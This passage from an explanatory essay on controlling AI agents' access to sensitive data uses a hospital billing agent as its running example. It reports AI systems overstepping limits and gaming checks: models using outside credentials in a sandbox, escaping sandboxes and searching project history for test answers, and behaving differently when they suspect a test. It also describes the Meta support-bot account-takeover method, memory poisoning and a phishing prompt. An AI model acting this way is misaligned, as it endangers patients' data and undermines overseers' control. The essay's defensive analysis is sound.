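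The 70% could include companies that stopped approving calendar invitations but still approve every payment, so it does not mean that 70% of organisations let agents act without any approval. The survey also does not show that the newly delegated actions were dangerous. The 49% is more worrying for sensitive data, because an organisation that cannot trace an agent's actions may be unable to tell which patients a leak affected.

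Illumio, which published the survey, sells software that limits connections between systems, so it benefits if companies worry about excess access. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the respondents came from 10 markets and that 24% said AI had accessed data it should not have reached. Although 69% agreed that limiting AI's access matters more than trying to predict every threat, only 25% named explicitly defined permitted actions as one of their two main controls. Nandakumara says this is because nobody wants to disrupt a useful agent, so companies plan to restrict it once they understand it better but rarely reach that point.

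A smaller survey found a similar gap between belief and practice. Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, questioned 202 decision-makers at large organisations for Cequence, another security vendor. Of these, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% set agents up with least privilege. TechInformed reports that 65% knew of an agent acting outside its intended scope or authorised access, although more than half of those cases were near misses. The 65% is far above Illumio's 24%, probably in part because it covers any action outside an agent's scope, while Illumio's covers only access to data.

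ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and govern computer systems, has less commercial interest in this area. In its 2026 poll, 36% of respondents said that people approve most AI-generated actions before they happen, and 26% said that people review selected decisions or patterns afterwards. A further 20% did not know how people oversaw AI at their organisation. All these figures are self-reported, and none of the surveys checked them against actual permissions or logs. They are good evidence that many organisations lack basic records, but weak evidence of how often agents do harm.

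### Meta's account-recovery assistant

A case from spring 2026 shows how one missing condition can expose sensitive data. Meta had authorized an AI support assistant to help people locked out of their Instagram accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reported on 1 June that instructions for tricking the assistant were circulating on the messaging service Telegram, and that intruders had briefly defaced the Obama White House account.

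The attack needed little skill. According to Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026), attackers found out where an account's owner lived and used a VPN, which disguises a user's location, to appear to be in the same region. They started an ordinary password reset, opened the support chat and asked the assistant to change the account's email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to the attacker's address, which let the attacker take over the account.

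PointGuard AI's *Meta Support Chatbot Hands Over Instagram Accounts* dates the attacks to between mid-April and 31 May and reports Meta's upper bound of 20,225 affected accounts. The intruders could have seen direct messages, contact details and birth dates. Meta disabled the tool and cancelled the password-reset links it had produced.

The assistant was a confused deputy. Setting limits would have prevented the takeovers. In a permission table, the row for changing an email address would have included a condition such as *only after the owner proves ownership*, and the account system would have enforced it regardless of what the assistant concluded from the chat. Testing should also have caught the omission, since a request to change someone else's address is an obvious example of one that should fail.

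The condition is hard to write because people use account recovery when they have lost their usual way of proving who they are. Requiring a code sent to the old address would lock out some genuine owners. Meta could have sent those cases to a person or asked for other proof, but either would have slowed recovery, and the assistant was presumably meant partly to speed it up.

### What the procedure costs

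Delay is the most visible drawback. SecureWorld's *Your Organization's AI Trust Infrastructure Is Failing, Survey Says* describes a survey by AvePoint, a software vendor, in which nearly nine in ten companies had postponed AI deployments because of concerns about data security and governance, by an average of almost six months. In the same survey, 88% reported at least one security incident involving agents in the past year, so the delays may have been worthwhile, though the survey cannot show whether they prevented any incidents.

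The limits will also block legitimate work. If Alice changes her address, the gateway will refuse the report until someone confirms the new address. If the billing manager is ill on the last day of the month, nobody can approve the email. The hospital can reduce these problems by naming a deputy and checking Alice's address a week before the report is due, but it cannot remove them without loosening the limits.

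Like an outright ban, a slow approval process may push staff towards unofficial tools, which Clinton warns come with no monitoring and usually no off switch. Such tools can do considerable harm even if they don't act on their own. In October, Johns Hopkins notified 3,182 patients after a worker uploaded patient data to an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*). The report does not suggest that a slow approval process drove the worker to use the tool, but strict limits on an official agent would not have protected those patients.

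Anthropic gave its compliance analysts, who are not engineers, an internal platform where they built their own agents in view of the security team. A hospital could give clerks a similar platform with fictional patient accounts and require the full approval procedure only when an agent needs real ones. An agent that summarises the public price list might then get approval in a day, leaving the privacy officer more time for agents that open patient accounts.

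## Where the comparison with human staff fails

Much of the hospital's procedure resembles training a billing clerk. The agent starts on 20 accounts, a clerk compares its reports with ones made by hand, and the manager approves what it sends. These steps work for human clerks partly because a clerk remains the same person from month to month, remembers being corrected, and can lose the job. Managers rarely have to think about these properties in people, but if an agent lacks one, the hospital needs another control in its place.

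### A stable character

How a clerk works in the first weeks is evidence of how they will work in later months, because people's habits change slowly. A given version of a model stays the same from one report to the next and, unlike a clerk, has no debts, grudges or bad days. But its maker can replace it with a version that has almost the same name but behaves very differently.

Anthropic measured one such difference in a sandbox that it had deliberately weakened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2, released five months later, did so in 3.1%. An intern who used other people's passwords as often as Mythos 5 did would be very unlikely to improve that much in five months.

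The percentages show that one model's record can be poor evidence about its replacement. In this case, an organisation that kept Mythos 5 to preserve its agent's record would have kept the riskier model. The percentages don't estimate how often either model would misuse credentials at a hospital, because the weak sandbox made misuse easy.

However, newer models are not safer in every respect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the version in between, describes the model's results on the company's standard safety evaluations as "mixed" compared with Mythos 5. Anthropic's incident-response agent also began doing a new kind of work when only its model had changed.

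New models can come out faster than an agent can reach the top of the Cloud Security Alliance's levels, which takes at least 14 weeks. Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, according to Schenck (2026), in *Anthropic's too-scary-to-release AI hacking tool is actually coming out*. The system card for Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, 12 weeks later, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed 10 weeks after that, on 9 November. (A hospital would probably use Fable, which is the same model with stronger safeguards.) If a hospital adopted every release immediately and restarted the evaluation each time, its agent could reach Senior but never Principal, the top level.

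The hospital should therefore attach a record to one combination of model version, harness, instructions and tools, and prevent the version from changing without notice. When it changes models, it can reuse the old test cases but not the old score. For example, it could run the new model on the last six monthly reports, covering 2,400 accounts in an evening, with a test mailbox in place of Alice's address. If the model made no errors, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would be about 0.125%, assuming errors in different accounts are independent. The hospital would need a lawful reason to have kept those accounts, and old reports can't test situations that have never come up.

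A model's good behaviour on probation may also not continue afterwards, because models often suspect that they are being tested, as *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses.

### Learning from correction

Suppose the agent puts patients' initials beside their balances, and the manager tells it to stop. A clerk would remember this next month and probably realise that dates of birth should stay out too. The agent's model does not change when someone corrects it, so the correction lasts only if the harness saves it, in the agent's instructions or a memory file, and loads it for the next report.

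Anthropic warns that if a malicious instruction gets into an agent's stored memory, the agent reloads that instruction every time it starts. A saved line such as "The manager prefers full names in the report" might come from a patient's note but look like a genuine correction. People misremember instructions too, but a clerk would usually know whether one came from the manager or from a patient.

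Saved corrections can also disappear. Clinton expects more capable models to make long, careful prompts unnecessary, so developers will cut them. That would remove any control that existed only in the prompt.

The hospital should turn every important correction into a rule in ordinary software and add a test for it. Here, the program that formats the report would remove any column not on a fixed list, and a test report containing initials would confirm that it works. Preferences about wording can stay in the instructions, in a file that only the manager can edit. This takes more effort than telling a clerk once, but the rule also applies to every later model, whereas each new clerk would have to be told again.

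### Fear of consequences

A clerk tempted to look up a neighbour's bill knows that the hospital records the access and could dismiss anyone who misuses records. Some people snoop anyway, and people also behave well for better reasons, but deterrence is one reason a hospital can let staff open more records than they need and check the logs afterwards.

An agent has no job or professional licence to lose. The Alliance's framework demotes an agent after a serious incident, which resembles a penalty for an employee. Demotion is useful because it removes access, but the hospital can't expect the threat of it to deter the agent. Training can make a model less inclined to misuse data, but Anthropic points out that protections in the model affect only what an agent tends to do, not what it can do. Wide access with later checks is therefore unsuitable for agents, and the database has to block the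 other 49,600 accounts from the start.

Consequences still matter to the people who deploy the agent. Clinton argues that only people with the authority to accept a risk can do so. The bank BNY launched its first "digital employee" in 2025, and Ferrazzi and Smith quote one of its executives as saying that accountability always remains with the bank's people. If the agent exposes a patient's record, the hospital should investigate who chose its permissions and who approved its work, as well as demoting the agent.

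### Common sense about secrets

Most interns know without being told that they shouldn't discuss a patient's diagnosis in a lift. Models have learned many such norms but apply them unevenly. In tests by Guo and colleagues, agents protected credit-card details far better than bookings or personal preferences, which can be just as private in some settings.

Some of what staff know is not written down. Suppose one of the 400 patients is Alice's sister. The clerks may all know this and would ask the manager before sending Alice anything about that account. The agent cannot learn this from the billing data. Ferrazzi and Smith warn that people who think of an agent as a teammate may assume that it shares the organisation's context. Someone at the hospital has to remove the sister's account from the approved list or arrange for another auditor to handle it.

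A more capable model may not solve this problem. Anthropic finds that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Some students would also look up the answers, but they would know it was cheating.

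The hospital can't list every unwritten rule, so it has to refuse access by default and withhold diagnoses and notes, which means the agent needs less discretion.

### Human speed

A clerk who takes two minutes to open and read an account would need about 42 working weeks to read all 50,000. An agent that reads one account a second could finish in 14 hours. A manager who checks on the clerk once a day would probably notice a problem after a few hundred accounts. If the agent started when the manager left at six in the evening, it could read every account by eight the next morning.

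If an agent reads *r* accounts a second and *t* seconds pass before someone stops it, it can read up to

*r* × *t*

accounts. At one account a second, a ten-minute delay allows 600. Limiting the agent to one account every ten seconds reduces that to 60, and the monthly report still takes only about 67 minutes.

The Cloud Security Alliance asks for limits on the rate of operations and the impact of each action, and for a switch that lets a person stop an agent in under a second. The switch helps less than its speed suggests, because most of the delay may come before anyone realises something is wrong. The rate limit reduces the damage during that time. A limit on the total number of accounts an agent can read is better still, since a slow agent that nobody notices could eventually read everything while staying within the rate limit.

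Agents also need a different review schedule from staff. Annual or quarterly reviews may suit staff whose duties change slowly, but Clinton argues that a quarterly risk register can't govern systems that change faster than people can record the risks. A new model or tool should trigger an immediate review.

### One person in one place

A clerk can work in only one place at a time, so security software raises an alert when someone signs in from two distant cities within an hour. Such sign-ins may be normal for an agent with copies in several data centres. The hospital can replace this check by giving every run its own identifier, setting a maximum number of simultaneous runs, and flagging any run that its scheduler did not start.

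Copies of one model can also share faults. Suppose a supplier changes the layout of a billing form, and each of 1,000 interns independently has a 1% chance of misreading it. If 1,000 copies of one model read the form instead, and the model has a 1% chance of misreading the new layout, then in the extreme case either every copy misreads it or none does.

| | 1,000 independent interns | 1,000 copies with a fully shared fault |
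|---|---|---|
| Average number who misread the form | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that nobody misreads it | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that more than 30 misread it | Less than one in a million | 1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 misread it | Practically zero | 1% |

The average number of errors is the same, but the interns almost always make a few, so the manager learns that the form is confusing. The copies of the agent usually make none, and occasionally they all fail together. Checking more copies on the same old form would not reveal the fault.

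Real copies fall somewhere in between, because they read different accounts and their outputs vary randomly. If each of *n* copies errs with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two copies' errors is ρ, the variance of the number of errors is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

If 1,000 workers err independently, each with probability *p* = 1%, the standard deviation of the total is about 3 errors. A correlation of 0.1 between their errors raises it to about 32. These numbers are illustrative, and the correlation for a real billing agent could be higher or lower.

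If an attacker's wording works on one copy of a model, it will probably work on others because the copies share the same faults. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the same prompt succeeded in 24 of 25 runs. Among a thousand interns, someone would probably find the request odd and ask about it, though nobody ran that comparison.

Shared faults also weaken review by a second agent. Suppose the billing agent misreads 2% of odd balances and the reviewing agent misses 10% of errors. If the reviewer is equally likely to miss any error, 0.2% of those balances will be wrong in the report. If both agents use the same model and misread the same balances, the figure could stay at 2%. Anthropic describes a related danger, in which one agent trusts another's output more than raw text from a tool because the output came from "us".

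Using a different model for the reviewing agent may help, though models from different companies can still share faults because they learn from much of the same text. Checking the totals with ordinary arithmetic avoids that problem. The hospital should also introduce a new version to a few copies first and have a way to stop all of them at once. An advantage of shared software is that a correction reaches every copy immediately, whereas retraining 1,000 interns would take much longer and some would forget the correction.

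### What the comparison still gets right

Phishing deceives people too. Anthropic says that a human contractor who received the phishing script would have done what Claude did. The company did not test this, but it is plausible because the request looked like ordinary work from a colleague. That is a good reason not to hold agents to a standard that no employee meets, and a reason to apply egress controls to staff as well.

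The comparison may also persuade managers to limit access. A manager who has never heard of prompt injection still knows not to give a new intern the keys to every filing cabinet. People are also likely to compare agents with staff whatever security experts advise. Ferrazzi and Smith cite a 2025 study by MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm BCG in which 76% of executives saw agentic AI more as a coworker than as a tool.

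But human job titles may make supervision worse. Ferrazzi and Smith also cite research by Emma Wiles of Boston University, who found that people caught 18% fewer errors when told the work came from an "AI employee" instead of a chatbot. "Intern" might have a different effect, since people expect interns to make mistakes. Still, the result is a reason not to assume, as the Alliance's framework does, that thinking of agents as digital employees helps people see the risks.

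Much of the advice is sound without the comparison to human staff. Limited access reduces the damage from any error, whether a person or an agent makes it. Checking an agent's early work finds faults in the instructions as well as in the model. A named owner is useful because someone has to decide when the agent should stop.

Promotion after a period of good behaviour is harder to justify for an agent, because a clean record is weak evidence of how it will handle new kinds of action or how a new model will behave. Supervisors should not expect an agent to grow into the job. If the billing agent's work improves, the hospital should find out whether the model, the instructions or the accounts changed, because each change calls for a different test.

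### Four other comparisons

| Comparison | Useful advice | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted insider who may be compromised | Keep controls outside the agent, record its actions and be able to stop it | How little access the task needs, and misuse within that access |
| Service account | Give the agent its own identity for one job | The agent chooses its steps and can follow hostile text |
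| Outside contractor | Agree the scope, the results and an end date | The agent can't sign a contract or pay for damage |
| Legal agent | Decide whom the agent acts for and what it may commit them to | Software can't owe legal duties |

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made the case for the insider comparison in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026). He argues that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, so organisations should assume from the start that a model is compromised. They should decide for themselves what it can reach, test the whole system under attack, and keep records that don't depend on the model's own account. An authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task.

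This comparison avoids the biggest weakness of the intern comparison because it does not depend on the agent having a good character. To guard against shared faults, Nadella advises that no model should verify its own work and no important outcome should depend on a single model, but warns that an organisation that relies on models to watch other models can end up with "nested black boxes". At the hospital, a second model could flag a suspicious report, but the gateway's fixed rule should still decide who can receive it.

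An insider already has access by definition, so the comparison alone gives little guidance on how much access to give an agent. Brown (2026), in *The Insider Problem*, quotes advice from Nadim Abdo, a Microsoft vice president, that an agent should "begin with no authority" and receive only the authority an approved task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. Brown, a consultant, points out that a manipulated agent could still misuse a narrow permission. An expense agent with exactly the right access could approve a fake reimbursement, although it couldn't access the payroll. Microsoft sells products that control agents' access, but following the advice doesn't require buying them.

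The service-account comparison best fits the billing agent's scheduled work, and it leads to narrow permissions without any assumptions about the agent's character. But it can mislead people used to conventional programs. For example, a security team might check what an agent can open without checking what text it reads or whom it can message.

The contractor comparison is close to what Ferrazzi and Smith call treating an agent as a service provider. The organisation defines the result, the limits and the cases that the agent must refer to a person, and lets the agent choose the method. They worry that managers may delegate the outcome and lose track of how the work is done. With patient records, the method matters as much as the outcome, because an agent could upload every account to a hosted service and still produce an accurate report. The hospital can make the agent's supplier liable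 under a contract, but that compensates for damage without preventing it.

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for someone else, called the principal, and owes them duties such as loyalty, obedience and confidentiality. Software can't owe these duties or be sued for breaking them. The comparison is still useful for dealings with outsiders. Suppose the billing agent writes to Alice that the hospital will extend her contract by six months. If the hospital had led her to believe that the agent could make such promises, a court might hold the hospital to the extension. An insider-risk programme could easily overlook this danger because no data leaks. A gateway that sends only the reviewed report prevents it.

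### JPMorgan and other people's agents

All these comparisons are harder to apply when the agent belongs to someone else. On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on an earnings call that the bank would not let just any outside agent in because "that's just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that the bank blocks outside agents from logging in to or acting on customers' accounts. Other large US banks are also restricting agents, according to *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026).

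A JPMorgan spokesperson told Hong that the bank blocks agents it detects using customers' banking credentials, but supports data sharing that customers authorise through open-banking providers. These providers pass account data to other companies' apps. Meta's personal agent Muse, for example, can use one of them, Plaid, to see balances and transactions in connected accounts.

The bank has good reason to object to shared logins. They have the same drawbacks as letting the billing agent use the manager's login, and here the agent could also make payments. Brown calls such an agent an insider that the bank did not hire and whose access it can't limit. The bank also can't put the agent on probation, inspect its instructions or choose its model. The hospital would have the same problem if Alice gave her own agent her password to collect the report.

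The incidents Hong gives as background support the decision less strongly. They include agents that gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics service, and a criminal campaign in which three agents allegedly helped steal more than 600,000 card records. Neither involved a customer's own assistant misusing an account. Data sharing also carries risks, since an agent that can only read transactions can still reveal a payment to a psychiatric clinic.

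Instead of refusing an AI agent access, an organisation can limit what the agent is allowed to do. In August, the German bank Scalable Capital let customers connect ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to its investment platform. The assistants could analyse portfolios, set up savings plans and place trades, but customers had to approve each trade, and the assistants couldn't make payments or withdraw money. A manipulated assistant could therefore still suggest a bad investment, but it couldn't transfer a customer's money to an attacker.

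Meta and Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, are developing a protocol called Poppy that would let a personal agent identify itself and obtain the customer's permission. A bank could then distinguish the agent from the customer, which it cannot do when the two share a login. The bank would still have to offer permissions narrower than the customer's own and enforce them on every request.
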